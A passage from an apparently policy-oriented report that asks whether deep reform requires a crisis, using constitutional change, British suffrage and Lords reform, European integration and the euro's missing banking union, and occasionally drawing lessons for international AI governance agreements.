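Constitutions set out who holds authority and what the state may compel, so they are a better test of deep reform than the tariffs and banking rules in the economists' data. They are also a hard test, because the politicians who must vote for a change would often lose power by it.

### New constitutions usually follow an upheaval

*Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (Elster 1995) finds that countries almost always write new constitutions after a crisis or in some other exceptional circumstance. The essay lists eight such circumstances: social and economic crisis, revolution, regime collapse, fear of regime collapse, defeat in war, reconstruction after war, creation of a new state, and liberation from colonial rule. It identifies one clear exception, Sweden in 1974, and one doubtful exception, Canada in 1982.

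Not all eight involve large harm. A new state needs a constitution even if no one has been hurt. France's 1958 constitution, which Charles de Gaulle pushed through while the army threatened to rebel, followed a threatened crisis. Elster also counts the American constitution of 1787 as the product of a crisis, though the economy was prosperous, because many people believed that the country was badly governed. Counting perceived crises, as Friedman's "actual or perceived" also does, makes the claim hard to refute.

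According to Elster, a constitution binds future generations, so its writers should work in calm conditions and argue impartially. But the call for a new constitution usually comes in turbulent times, when people bargain with threats. At the American convention, Gouverneur Morris told the small states that the country must unite and added, "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." In France in 1789, the king moved troops close to the assembly at Versailles, and the assembly relied on the Paris crowds to protect it.

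The other paradox is that people who have all the time they need to find a good solution may find none, because nobody loses by waiting. Elster's examples are Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where attempts at constitutional reform had failed. Canada still supports the argument, since two packages of amendments failed there in 1990 and 1992. Poland no longer does, because it adopted a full constitution in 1997, two years after Elster's essay came out.

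Elster studied only written constitutions, mostly ones adopted as a whole. This leaves out Britain, which has no single constitutional document. The sample also overrepresents periods of upheaval, because politicians can amend parts of a working constitution, and those who write a new one have often just seen the old order collapse.

### Replacing a constitution and amending one

In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced 792 constitutions worldwide from 1789 to 2006. The average one lasted 17 years, and only an estimated 19 per cent would reach 50. A constitution's risk of ending rose by about half with defeat in war and more than doubled with a coup. A move towards autocracy also raised the risk, but a move towards democracy had no clear independent effect. More than half of constitutions survived shocks like these, so a crisis does not always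 lead to a constitution being replaced.

About half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a change of regime. The rest are weak evidence for reform without a crisis, because many rulers rewrite constitutions to suit themselves. The Dominican Republic has adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, most of them under governments that stayed authoritarian.

Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution with flexible amendment rules had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one with rigid rules. Constitutions that let courts review laws also lasted longer. Politicians who can amend a text, or ask judges to reinterpret it, have less reason to replace it. Negretto, in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, argues similarly that Latin American countries tend to replace constitutions when crises are frequent or when politicians cannot adapt the existing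 text. But later research found that the formal difficulty of amendment is a poor predictor of how often countries amend, so the 70 per cent figure is less secure than it looks.

Countries amend their constitutions more often than they replace them. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, 2009) estimates that four or five constitutions are replaced in a typical year and 10 to 15 are amended. Most amendments are small. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions, compared with 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced.

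The labels "amendment" and "new constitution" can mislead. In *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, Law and Whalen (2020) used software to measure how much of the text changed in more than 1,000 constitutional changes. Some amendments amounted to a new constitution, and many "new" constitutions changed little. Changes were also larger when more time had passed since the last one. Law and Whalen conclude that demand for change builds up unless small adjustments meet it. Their method measures only changes in wording, so it would understate the effect of a short clause that moved a lot of authority.

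A count of new constitutions can miss major changes. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found in November 2025 that none of 25 Western countries had written a new constitution this century. He lists Belgium's 1831 constitution as still in force, but under it Belgium has changed from a centralised state to a federal one. Luxembourg, whose constitution Jones dates to 1868, brought a "modernized" version into force in 2023 after amending it in several phases, according to ConstitutionNet's *In the World of Constitution-Building in 2023*.

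### Why Britain's elite shared the vote

Britain extended the right to vote in five main steps. The share of men who could vote rose from about 12 per cent to 17 per cent after the Reform Act of 1832, to 33 per cent after 1867 and to about 55 per cent after 1884. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, and in 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. Together, these piecemeal steps changed who held authority. People disagree about whether fear drove the reforms.

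Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could offer protesters money instead, but protesters would know that the payments might stop once the unrest ended. The vote is harder to take back, so granting it makes a promise of future payments more credible.

Suppose a revolution would leave the poor better off by 6 a year, after the destruction it caused. The elite can hand over at most 10 a year and will pay only in years when revolt is possible, which are a share q of all years. If people value each future year at 90 per cent of the year before, an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today, so the revolution is worth 60. In a dangerous year, the elite's promise is worth

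10 + (0.9 × q × 10) / (1 − 0.9) = 10 + 90q

If revolt is possible in a quarter of years, the promise is worth 32.5 to the poor, and they would revolt. With the vote they could collect 10 every year, which is worth 100, so the elite shares the vote to prevent a revolt. If revolt is possible in 80 per cent of years, the promise is worth 82, and the elite can keep the vote to itself. An occasional threat is therefore more likely to widen the franchise than a constant one.

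Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with the histories of Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They also note that income inequality in England and Wales rose until about 1871 and then fell, and that taxes grew from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. This timing fits the theory, but poorer voters would probably have raised taxes whatever the elite's reason for letting them vote.

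The model also fits Britain's gradual expansion of the vote poorly. It implies that extending the vote to some of the poor is useless unless they become the majority, but the 1832 Act extended it to only about 5 more men in every 100.

Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain how an elite might widen the franchise without being threatened. Politicians can win a small electorate by handing out favours, but as more people vote, the favours are spread too thinly and politicians have to offer programmes that benefit almost everyone.

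Suppose a town has 100 voters and a budget of 100, which could build a sewer worth 1.5 to every resident. A politician can beat the sewer by promising 51 voters about 1.96 each, even though the average voter then gets only 1. If 1,000 people can vote, the same budget gives a bare majority only about 0.2 each, so the sewer wins. The original 100 voters are better off sharing the vote, since they get 1.5 for certain instead of 1 on average. Lizzeri and Persico argue that public spending and political competition in nineteenth-century Britain followed this pattern. Their evidence comes from one country, and spending could have changed for other reasons.

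*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2011) is the most demanding test of whether the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights. Earlier researchers had found that strikes and riots coincided with wider voting rights, but whatever caused the unrest might also have caused the reform. Aidt and Jensen instead measured the threat by revolutionary events in other European countries between 1820 and 1938, giving more weight to events nearby or in places with a similar language. A revolution in Paris should frighten a government in Copenhagen, but Danish party politics is unlikely to have caused it. After the revolutions of 1848, Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all reformed (Democratic Audit, *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*).

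Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions abroad led to wider voting rights, whether they measured the share of adults who could vote or the chance of a reform in a given year. They allowed for income, education, urban growth and the spread of ideas between countries. They also found some evidence that war led to reform, and little support for the theory that countries democratise as they modernise.

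This makes fear of revolution a better explanation for the early reforms than a desire for better public spending. Lord Grey, who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." But an average across Europe does not establish what caused each reform. When Britain extended the vote to women under 30 in 1928, nobody expected them to revolt. Millions of older women could already vote and parties were competing for their votes, so the earlier reform had created supporters for the later one, as Dewatripont and Roland would predict. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that other motives mattered, especially for women's suffrage.

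### The House of Lords, devolution and the Supreme Court

Until 1911 the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, could block any bill. In 1909 it rejected a budget that raised taxes on the wealthy. The Liberal government fought two elections in 1910 and then threatened to have the king create enough new lords to outvote the old ones. The Lords gave way, and the Parliament Act of 1911 took away their veto over money bills and let the Commons pass most other bills without their consent after a two-year delay. A second Act cut the delay to one year in 1949.

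Parliament framed the 1911 Act as a first step towards a chamber on a "popular instead of hereditary basis". A 1958 Act let prime ministers appoint members for life. This was an example of layering, because the new members sat beside the hereditary ones. In 1999 the Labour government removed all but 92 of the hereditary members. It kept the 92 under a deal with the Conservative leader in the Lords, who could have delayed the bill.

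Devolution, the transfer of powers to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, happened quickly in the late 1990s after decades of debate. A royal commission recommended Scottish and Welsh assemblies in 1973. In a 1979 referendum, most Scots who voted said yes, but they made up only a third of the electorate, short of the 40 per cent the law required. From 1989 Labour, the Liberal Democrats, churches, councils and trade unions worked out a new scheme in a Scottish convention, which the Conservatives and the Scottish National Party refused to join. After Labour won the 1997 election, Scots approved a parliament by about three to one, and Welsh voters approved an assembly by less than one percentage point. Northern Ireland's 1998 settlement differs because it ended a conflict that had killed about 3,500 people.

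The UK Supreme Court replaced a committee of judges who sat in the House of Lords. The government announced the plan in 2003, Parliament passed it in 2005 and the court opened in 2009. Parliament had already voted in 1873 to end the Lords' role as a court, but a new government reversed the decision before it took effect. The change is a borderline case of deep reform, because the new court's powers were nearly the same as the old committee's.

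### Sweden, Finland and Belgium

Sweden's 1974 constitution is the clearest case of a country replacing its constitution in calm conditions. The previous one had lasted 165 years. Two parliamentary commissions worked on the new one for almost two decades, and Parliament adopted some of the changes early, including the move from two chambers to one. Under a 1971 compromise between the parties, the king kept the title of head of state, but his formal role of choosing the prime minister passed to the speaker of parliament.

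Sweden's new constitution changed less in practice than on paper, because kings had lost most of their real power by the 1920s and the text largely wrote down what politicians already did. A government that waits until practice has changed will find it easier to pass a reform without a crisis, but the reform will shift less power.

Finland's reform shifted more power. Its president had dominated politics for much of the Cold War, choosing governments and dissolving parliament. A committee studied a full revision of the constitution in the early 1970s but could not agree, so lawmakers later changed it one part at a time. Reforms in 1991 limited presidents to two consecutive terms and stopped them from dissolving parliament unless the prime minister asked. A new chapter on rights followed in 1995. The constitution that took effect in 2000 combined the old texts and let parliament choose the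 prime minister. Finland had been through a deep recession in the early 1990s, but reformers did not give it as a reason for the changes.

Belgium is harder to classify. Its Dutch-speaking and French-speaking politicians moved powers from the central state to communities and regions in 1970, 1980 and 1988, and in 1993 the constitution declared the country federal. No large harm preceded any of these steps. But the language dispute brought down several governments, including one in 1968 over whether the French-speaking part of a university could stay in a Dutch-speaking town, and many politicians feared that the country would break up. Belgium could be classed as a threatened crisis if this fear was decisive, or as calm if the reforms came from decades of ordinary bargaining. The first reading seems somewhat better, since both sides kept making concessions they disliked.

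### Writing a constitution in stages

Elster's first paradox is that a crisis creates the will for a new constitution but spoils the discussion. In *What's in a Name?*, the constitutional lawyer Vicki Jackson suggests that a country can get round this by agreeing on a few basics at once and settling the rest later.

Poland amended its communist-era constitution in 1989, adopted a short "Small Constitution" in 1992 to divide power between president and parliament, and did not settle rights and the role of the church until 1997. Hungary made about 100 amendments that altered almost 90 per cent of its old text. South Africa planned its stages in advance. Negotiators from the old regime and the opposition agreed on an interim constitution with 34 binding principles, and the parliament elected in 1994 wrote the final text. A new Constitutional Court checked the text against the principles and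 rejected the first version, which parliament corrected in about a month.

The court mattered because each side could accept an unfinished deal if it trusted an independent body to enforce the part already agreed. Iraq's drafters had only a few months to write a constitution in 2005 and, under American pressure, declined an available extension. Most Sunni areas voted against the constitution.

Jackson warns that her cases are hard to generalise from and that delay can do harm. In Czechoslovakia, a slow process may have given Slovak leaders time to decide that they preferred their own country. Arato (2014), in *Time and Sequence in Changes of Constitutional Regimes*, adds that the staged method works best when neither the old rulers nor their opponents can govern alone. The Hungarian case also shows the danger of easy amendment, because a party that won two thirds of parliament in 2010 could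 replace the constitution the next year without the opposition's agreement.

All of these countries began their reforms after a regime had collapsed or agreed to give up power. Their experience supports the view that reformers can make a large change in stages, but not that they can start one in calm times.

### Reforms that failed

Iceland tried to replace its constitution after its banks collapsed in 2008. In 2010, voters elected 25 citizens to draft a new one. The Supreme Court annulled the election over its procedures, and parliament then appointed almost all of the same people. They published drafts online, invited comments and finished in four months. In a non-binding referendum in 2012, two thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis of a new constitution. Parliament never passed it, and the 1944 constitution is still in force.

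Iceland's failed reform is evidence that a crisis is not sufficient for constitutional change. It is weaker evidence against gradual reform, because the drafters tried to replace the whole text at once. Iceland's constitution requires two parliaments to approve a change, with an election in between. Sweden has the same rule, but its main parties had agreed on their reform before the election, so the result could not block it. In Iceland, the established parties had little part in the draft, and the 2013 election brought in parties that did not support it.

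Britain provides a better example of a gradual reform that failed. In 1968 the government introduced a bill to end voting by hereditary lords, after talks with the other parties. Some MPs thought the bill went too far and others thought it did not go far enough, and together they stalled it with long debates. The hereditary lords kept their votes for another 30 years. A bill for a mostly elected chamber failed in 2012 for similar reasons. Without a crisis, party leaders can agree on a reform and still fail to pass it, because their own members feel free to hold out.

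### What the calm reforms had in common

The years in the table run from the first serious proposal to adoption, and some starting dates are debatable. The choice of countries favours gradual reform, so the share of cases without a crisis is not evidence of how common such cases are.

| Reform | Mark | Years | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Reform Act, 1832 | Threatened crisis | 47 | None |
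| Britain: vote for many urban workers, 1867 | Threatened crisis (borderline: none) | 15 | None |
| Britain: vote for many rural workers, 1884 | None | 12 | None |
| Britain: vote for nearly all men and most women over 30, 1918 | Crisis (First World War) | 51 for women | None |
| Britain: equal vote for women, 1928 | None | 9 | None |
| Britain: end of the Lords' veto, 1911 | None, despite a bitter deadlock | 4 | None |
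| Britain: removal of most hereditary lords, 1999 | None | 81 | None |
| Britain: Scottish and Welsh devolution, 1998 | None | 25 | None |
| Britain: Northern Ireland settlement, 1998 | Crisis | 25 | Suspended several times |
| Britain: Supreme Court, 2005 (borderline deep) | None | 132 | None |
| Sweden: new constitution, 1974 | None | 20 | None |
| Finland: new constitution, 1999 | None | 25 | None |
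| Belgium: federal state, 1993 | Threatened crisis (borderline: none) | More than 50 | None |

Eight of the thirteen reforms were not prompted by a crisis or the threat of one. Even excluding the Supreme Court and Sweden, where the shift of power was small, the others refute the claim that deep reform always needs a crisis.

In Sweden and Finland, commissions that included rival parties did most of the preparation for constitutional reform. Scotland's convention played a similar role but included only some of the parties. These bodies settled the details before anyone had to vote and made it harder for a new government to drop the plan. Sweden and Finland had demanding but usable rules for changing their constitutions, while Britain needed only an ordinary majority.

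Courts mattered less in Sweden, Finland and Britain, which reformed without a crisis, than in Poland, Hungary or South Africa. Swedish, Finnish and British politicians already trusted one another to keep an agreement, while the former enemies in the other three countries needed courts to enforce theirs. Governments negotiating over AI are more like those former enemies, so a step-by-step agreement between them would probably need an independent body to enforce the early steps.

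Five of the eight reforms adopted without a crisis took 20 years or more. The fastest, the end of the Lords' veto, took four years and followed two general elections that the government had fought largely on that question. An election can supply some of the pressure that Elster expected only a crisis to provide, but only if a party is willing to risk losing office for the reform.

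## European integration with and without crisis

The European Union (EU) is a group of 27 countries that have given some of their powers, especially over trade and competition, to common institutions whose laws bind every member. Twenty-one of them share a currency, the euro. Governments have built the EU one treaty at a time since 1951, and it is probably the largest example of deep, piecemeal reform.

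Jean Monnet, the French civil servant behind the first European institution, wrote in his memoirs that "Europe will be forged in crises". The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a foreign-policy institute, argues that the years since 2009 have proved him right, citing new financial institutions after the euro crisis, stronger border controls after the refugee arrivals of 2015 and a common recovery fund after the pandemic. Parsons and Matthijs (2014), in *European Integration Past, Present, and Future*, firmly rejected the claim for the earlier period, finding that many proclaimed crises led to no major response and that many large steps were taken without one. Both judgements can be right, because they cover different decades.

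### Coal, steel and a common market

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under one High Authority, in an organization that other countries could join. Armies depended on coal and steel, and Schuman said the plan would make a war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Six countries signed a treaty to create it in 1951.

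They also had more ordinary motives. *What is European Integration Really About?* (Spolaore, 2013) cites historians who think France wanted German coal and some control over German industry, while West Germany wanted an end to the caps on its output. The war had ended nearly six years before the treaty, just outside this report's five-year limit, but fear of another war was a stated reason for the Coal and Steel Community, so it counts as a response to a threatened crisis.

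In 1952 the same six governments signed a treaty for a European Defence Community with a common army. Combined with an accompanying plan for a political community, it would have amounted to a federation. The French parliament refused to ratify the treaty in 1954. Western Europe feared a Soviet attack at the time, but this threat of a crisis did not bring about the reform. Governments relied instead on NATO, the alliance led by the United States, which left each of them in charge of its own forces.

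Spolaore explains the different outcomes by what the countries were trying to share. Countries with different tastes and skills can still gain from trade, and often gain more because they differ. But an army has one command and one foreign policy behind it, so members that want different things come into conflict over how to use it.

Monnet and his allies concluded that they should stick to narrow economic tasks. The Treaty of Rome (1957) removed tariffs between the six countries and set up a Commission to propose laws, a Council of national ministers to pass them and a Court of Justice. The Suez crisis of 1956 came during the negotiations and may have made France keener to reach a deal, but the six foreign ministers had already launched the talks in 1955. No large harm to the six countries preceded the treaty, so its mark is "none".

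Writers on Europe often call a lost vote or a deadlock a crisis, and by that definition the Treaty of Rome did follow one. But a project that depends on negotiation between governments has nearly always had a recent deadlock, so counting deadlocks as crises makes Monnet's remark almost impossible to refute.

### Two court cases and a deadline

The next transfer of authority came from judges. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch company that imported chemicals from Germany, objected to a tariff that the Treaty of Rome forbade. In 1963 the Court of Justice ruled that a company could rely on the treaty directly in its own country's courts. A year later, in *Costa v ENEL*, the court ruled that European law overrides national law, including laws that a parliament passes later. That case began when Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer, refused to pay a small electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation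 of the power companies.

The treaty stated neither principle. Together they let any importer sue a government that broke the trade rules, and the government could not defeat the claim by passing a new law. This deep reform happened without a crisis or a vote in any parliament. It resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, since judges turned an agreement between states into something close to federal law.

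Spolaore argues that governments tolerated the rulings because these enforced free trade, which the governments wanted anyway. National courts later set limits. In 1993 the German Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's democracy restricts how far European powers can reach, and in 2009 it called the member states "the masters of the treaties".

Governments also resisted more directly. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, began boycotting the European institutions in protest at plans to strengthen them. The compromise that ended the boycott in 1966 gave every country a veto in practice on matters of very important national interest, so this crisis moved authority back towards national governments.

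The Single European Act of 1986 undid part of that compromise. The Commission, under its new president Jacques Delors, had listed nearly 300 laws it thought a single market needed. Governments set a deadline of 1992 and agreed to pass most of these laws by majority vote. Even the British government, which disliked sharing sovereignty, accepted majority voting because it wanted freer trade. Growth had been slow, but no disaster prompted the Act.

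### Why one step might lead to the next

The American political scientist Ernst Haas gave the classic explanation, which he called spillover, in 1958. Once governments manage one task together, they meet problems that they can solve only by sharing the next task too. This can happen because people like the results and ask for more, or because a shared task works badly by itself. George Ball, who worked with Monnet, recalled that Monnet knew it was irrational to separate coal and steel from the rest of the economy and expected the resulting awkwardness to push governments to integrate further.

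The euro is an example of this mechanism. Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, an Italian official who helped design the currency, argued that countries cannot combine free trade, free movement of capital, fixed exchange rates and separate national monetary policies. Suppose France and Germany fix the franc against the mark and let savers move money freely. If France cuts its interest rate to 3 per cent while Germany's stays at 6, savers sell francs and buy marks until France raises its rate again or lets the franc fall. European governments already had free trade and thought it needed fixed exchange rates. When they decided in the 1980s to let capital move freely too, they had to give up separate monetary policies.

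A rival school, led by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, holds that national governments have always been in charge and have shared powers only when it suited their producers. De Gaulle's boycott supports this view, and by the mid-1970s Haas's theory looked much less convincing. Parsons and Matthijs give more weight to the ideas of individual leaders than to economic interests or structural pressure.

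Spolaore points out a gap in the theory of spillover. If politicians can see that a small step will lead to a large one they don't want, they should refuse the small step. The theory therefore works only if politicians care mainly about the near future or understand the technical details less well than the officials proposing the steps.

### The euro goes ahead without its other half

Loth's *Negotiating the Maastricht Treaty* dates the struggle over monetary union from a summit in The Hague in December 1969. French governments wanted it partly to end the dominance of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bundesbank saw no reason to give that up. In June 1988 European leaders set up a committee under Delors, made up mostly of central bank governors. *25 Years After the Delors Report* (Enderlein and Rubio, 2014) stresses that the leaders asked it how monetary union could work, not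 whether it was desirable. This tied the governors to the project, and in April 1989 they unanimously approved a plan in three stages.

The Berlin Wall fell seven months later. Spolaore notes that most scholars reject the popular story that Germany literally traded the Deutsche Mark for French consent to reunification, because governments had already taken key decisions about the common currency. Enderlein and Rubio think the fall of the Wall pushed Germany to agree to an early date for the treaty negotiations. Ludlow, in *European Integration in the 1980s*, traces much of the agenda to the years before 1989. Governments signed the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The treaty's mark is "none", though a case exists for "threatened crisis" because some governments feared a larger Germany.

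Eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999 and gave control of their interest rates to the European Central Bank (ECB). Each still supervised its own banks and paid for their rescue, and they had no common budget large enough to help a member through a slump. The Delors committee had asked for more coordination, including binding limits on budget deficits and a common view of economic policy, and had accepted that countries in difficulty might sometimes need official loans with conditions attached. Governments adopted deficit limits, but when France and Germany broke them in 2003, they used their political weight to prevent any penalty.

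Governments deliberately left out shared bank supervision. *Europe's banking union at ten* (Véron, 2024) reports that the central bank governors agreed in November 1990 to propose a supervisory role for the ECB. James, in *Designing a Central Bank in the Run-Up to Maastricht*, writes that the governors cut it from their draft because the Bundesbank feared an implied promise to rescue failing banks, but Véron thinks James confuses two drafts. He describes the finance ministries as the main opponents. Governments had long protected their national banks, which in return bought government debt and lent to favoured companies, and the ministries did not want to lose that influence.

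On 6 November 1991 France, Germany, Luxembourg and Britain voted to delete the ECB's supervisory role from the treaty. Portugal, Italy, Spain and Denmark wanted to keep or strengthen it. The Dutch, who chaired the talks, saved it as an "enabling clause", which let governments give the ECB supervisory tasks later without a new treaty, but only if they all agreed.

Several experts saw the danger at once. In 1991 two American officials, drawing on a wave of savings bank failures in the United States, warned that national supervisors might compete for banks by being lenient. Véron finds that people mostly forgot these warnings after the early 1990s.

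Leaving each country to rescue its own banks created a vicious circle. Suppose a country has an annual output of 100 and public debt of 40, and its banks hold 20 of that debt. A property crash ruins the banks, and the government spends 30 on a rescue that leaves them with 6 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Public debt rises to 70, and nervous investors mark the government's bonds down by a fifth. The banks lose 4 on the bonds they hold, two thirds of their new capital, so they may need another rescue. A country with its own currency can have its central bank buy the bonds, but a euro member can't order the ECB to do so. A fund paid for by all members would interrupt the circle because the 30 would not fall on one government.

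Something like this happened from 2010. Ireland's public debt rose from about a quarter of its annual output in 2007 to more than a full year's output in 2011, largely because of its banks and the slump.

The euro shows the danger of dividing a reform in the wrong place, because countries could adopt a shared currency on its own but could not operate it safely that way. AI rules could go wrong similarly. If countries agreed to accept one another's safety approvals while each tested only its own developers, every country would have a reason to test leniently.

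### Could calm years have supplied the missing half?

Governments had about eight quiet years between the launch of the euro and the financial crisis. During that time, the ECB argued unsuccessfully that central banks should supervise banks. In 2002 Germany created a supervisor that was separate from its central bank and closely overseen by the finance ministry. In 2004 the EU set up a committee of national supervisors that could discuss common standards but had no power to enforce them.

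Governments even had a chance to reform bank supervision when they revised the EU treaties. A convention drafted a constitution for Europe in 2002 and 2003, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007 and in force from 2009, kept much of the constitution's content, including wider majority voting and more power for the European Parliament. It left the clause on bank supervision almost unchanged, still requiring unanimity. Lisbon shows that deep reform was possible in calm years, but that reform of bank supervision was not a priority.

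A simple example shows why the missing half was so hard to add. Take a government that values a shared currency alone at 3, a shared currency with shared supervision at −1, and neither at 0. In a calm year it refuses the complete package but accepts the currency alone. If a banking crisis then makes the currency unworkable without shared supervision, and leaving would cost it 10, it accepts supervision as the smaller loss. Let p be the chance of such a crisis. At the start, joining is worth

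3 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 3 − 4p

and the government joins as long as p is below 75 per cent. But suppose the crisis itself also costs 5 in lost jobs and output. Joining is then worth 3 − 9p, which is positive only when p is below a third.

Some of the euro's founders expected a crisis to bring about the further reforms it would need. In *Monnet's Error?*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2016) count the Italian politician Romano Prodi among them. Prodi said that the euro would oblige governments to create new economic instruments. "It is politically impossible to propose that now," he added, but some day a crisis would come. Guiso and colleagues object that this strategy works only if voters don't foresee where the first step leads.

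The best chance to include shared bank supervision was probably in 1991. France wanted the currency badly, and a group of governments that made shared supervision a condition might have won it. But the three largest countries all opposed it, and the smaller ones that favoured it never formed a firm coalition. Shared supervision was therefore possible without a crisis, but unlikely. A common budget was close to impossible, because it would have moved taxpayers' money between countries with very different finances. Those who wanted the euro had to choose between accepting an incomplete version and waiting a long time.

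### What the euro crisis changed

From 2010 governments created rescue funds that lent to Greece, Ireland, Portugal and others on strict conditions. In 2011 most of them still opposed a banking union. In June 2012, with Spain's banks in trouble, euro-area leaders agreed that the ECB should supervise banks. They used the enabling clause from 1991, which was valuable because it needed no new treaty, and Britain had blocked a change to the treaties on budget rules six months earlier. Véron, who had published a plan for a banking union in 2007, thinks the decision also gave the ECB the confidence to calm the bond markets that summer. The ECB began supervising banks in November 2014.

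The clause's history supports the view that governments should build institutions early and use them in a crisis. Ministers nearly deleted the power, and it went unused for two decades before it saved governments years of negotiation. But it couldn't prevent the crisis, because governments did not agree unanimously to use it until the damage was severe.

*Failing forward?* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2021) describes a cycle that fits these events. Governments that disagree settle on the least that all of them can accept. The resulting institution has gaps, the gaps cause or worsen a crisis, and governments respond with another partial fix. For example, the ECB became a supervisor partly so that a rescue fund could put money directly into failing banks, but the fund never did so. Governments had not completed the reform in the calm years before or after the crash. Common deposit insurance,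 which would protect savers across the euro area, was still missing in 2024, and Véron thought progress on it unlikely without another crisis.

Jones and colleagues explicitly reject Monnet's remark as a general law. They expect the cycle mainly under three conditions:

- The crisis affects many countries, is unfamiliar and seems to threaten the survival of the arrangement.
- European institutions already have some authority in the field, but not all of it.
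- Going back would cost more than going on.

Leaving the euro would have been ruinous, so even governments that disliked rescuing Greece preferred a rescue to expulsion. Countries had less reason to share more power where they could suspend a rule instead, as they did with open borders. In the same collection of articles, Emmons and Pavone show that the EU "failed to fail forward" when Hungary and Poland weakened their courts, because opponents of action found persuasive excuses for delay. The conditions are useful, but they come from explaining past cases, and nobody has used them to predict new ones.

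In 2020, in response to the pandemic, EU governments let the Commission borrow up to 750 billion euros on behalf of all members and give much of it away as grants. Martin Rhodes sees this as a creative response that went beyond the usual minimum, while David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia call the fund too small and note that it was officially temporary. In 2025, however, governments agreed to borrow jointly again, this time to lend money for defence.

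Existing institutions did not always help. According to *Is Europe really forged through crisis?* (Anghel and Jones, 2022), the rescue fund from the euro crisis offered 240 billion euros in cheap loans for health costs, but governments refused to borrow from it. The conditions attached to earlier rescues had probably damaged its reputation. An AI institution built early could also become useless in a later emergency because of its past conduct.

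Anghel and Jones also compare the pandemic with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Governments hoarded masks early in the pandemic and then came together. They were united at first after the invasion, but their common response later showed signs of weakening. Anghel and Jones conclude that we can learn little about where Europe is heading from the idea that it is forged through crisis.

Crises can also turn voters against the institutions they strengthen. Guiso and colleagues found in surveys of 15 countries that support for membership fell around 1992 and never fully recovered, and that the euro crisis damaged trust in European institutions more than trust in national ones. Rising unemployment contributed most to the discontent, but support for the currency held steady. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine, by contrast, strengthened people's attachment to Europe, according to surveys that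 Nicoli, van der Duin and colleagues (2024) ran in 2020 and late 2022. This is probably because both shocks came from outside and threatened every member, whereas the euro crisis set lenders against borrowers.

### The record and its conditions

The table counts years from the first serious proposal, as before.

| Step | Mark | Years | Later reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community, 1951 | Threatened crisis (borderline: crisis) | 1 | None |
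| Treaty of Rome, 1957 | None | 2 | None, though Britain left the EU in 2020 |
| *Van Gend en Loos* and *Costa v ENEL*, 1963–64 | None | No earlier proposal | None, but national courts set limits |
| Single European Act, 1986 | None | 2 | None |
| Maastricht Treaty and the euro, 1992 | None (borderline: threatened crisis) | 22 | None |
| Lisbon Treaty, 2007 | None | 4 | None |
| Rescue funds, 2010–12 | Crisis | 21 | None |
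| ECB bank supervision, 2012 | Crisis | 22 | None |
| Joint borrowing, 2020 | Crisis | 9 | Officially temporary, but repeated in 2025 |

None of the steps before 2010 clearly followed a crisis, but all three since then did. This may be because governments did the easier things first. Free trade benefits every member to some degree, while sharing the cost of failed banks or public debt moves money from one country to another. The list also leaves out quiet changes in ordinary law and failures such as the European Defence Community.

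The steps taken without a crisis depended on conditions that most groups of countries lack, including a permanent court whose rulings national judges would apply and a Commission that could draft a proposal, wait for a good moment and try again after a defeat. The EU later used the same institutions to pass its AI Act. Countries negotiating over AI outside the EU have neither such a court nor such a commission, so each step would need a new agreement.

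The early steps in European integration also dealt with narrow economic tasks. AI is harder to treat that way because frontier models are both commercial products and military assets. The Coal and Steel Community is an encouraging precedent, since it controlled war materials through rules on production and trade. But one of its members was a defeated Germany, which gained from accepting limits, and neither the United States nor China is in that position.

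The early treaties relied on agreement among leaders and on voters who paid little attention. That tacit consent weakened after the Maastricht Treaty, when referendums and angry campaigns made each new treaty risky. A government that plans to regulate AI in small technical steps could have the same trouble if the public starts to care about the subject before the steps are complete.

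## Financial regulation with and without crisis

Constitutions and European treaties have often changed in calm years, but financial rules have done so less often. Financial regulation is the best evidence for the view that deep reform needs a crisis. Almost every famous American financial law followed a panic, a crash or a scandal.

Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* surveys three centuries of English and American rules on trading in shares and bonds and concludes that most of the major ones came right after prices crashed. Banner argues that the public always distrusts speculators, but while prices are rising, too many people are making money to want restrictions. When prices fall, much of that opposition disappears. Banner calls this a general trend and "not an absolute rule". New technology had no comparable effect. Traders were among the first to use the telegraph and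 the telephone, but no burst of regulation followed either.

### The American sequence

In 1907 a panic ruined several banks. The United States had no central bank to lend to the others, so the financier J.P. Morgan organised a private rescue. Congress first responded with a stopgap law in 1908, which the Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls "feeble". The law also set up a commission to study central banks abroad.

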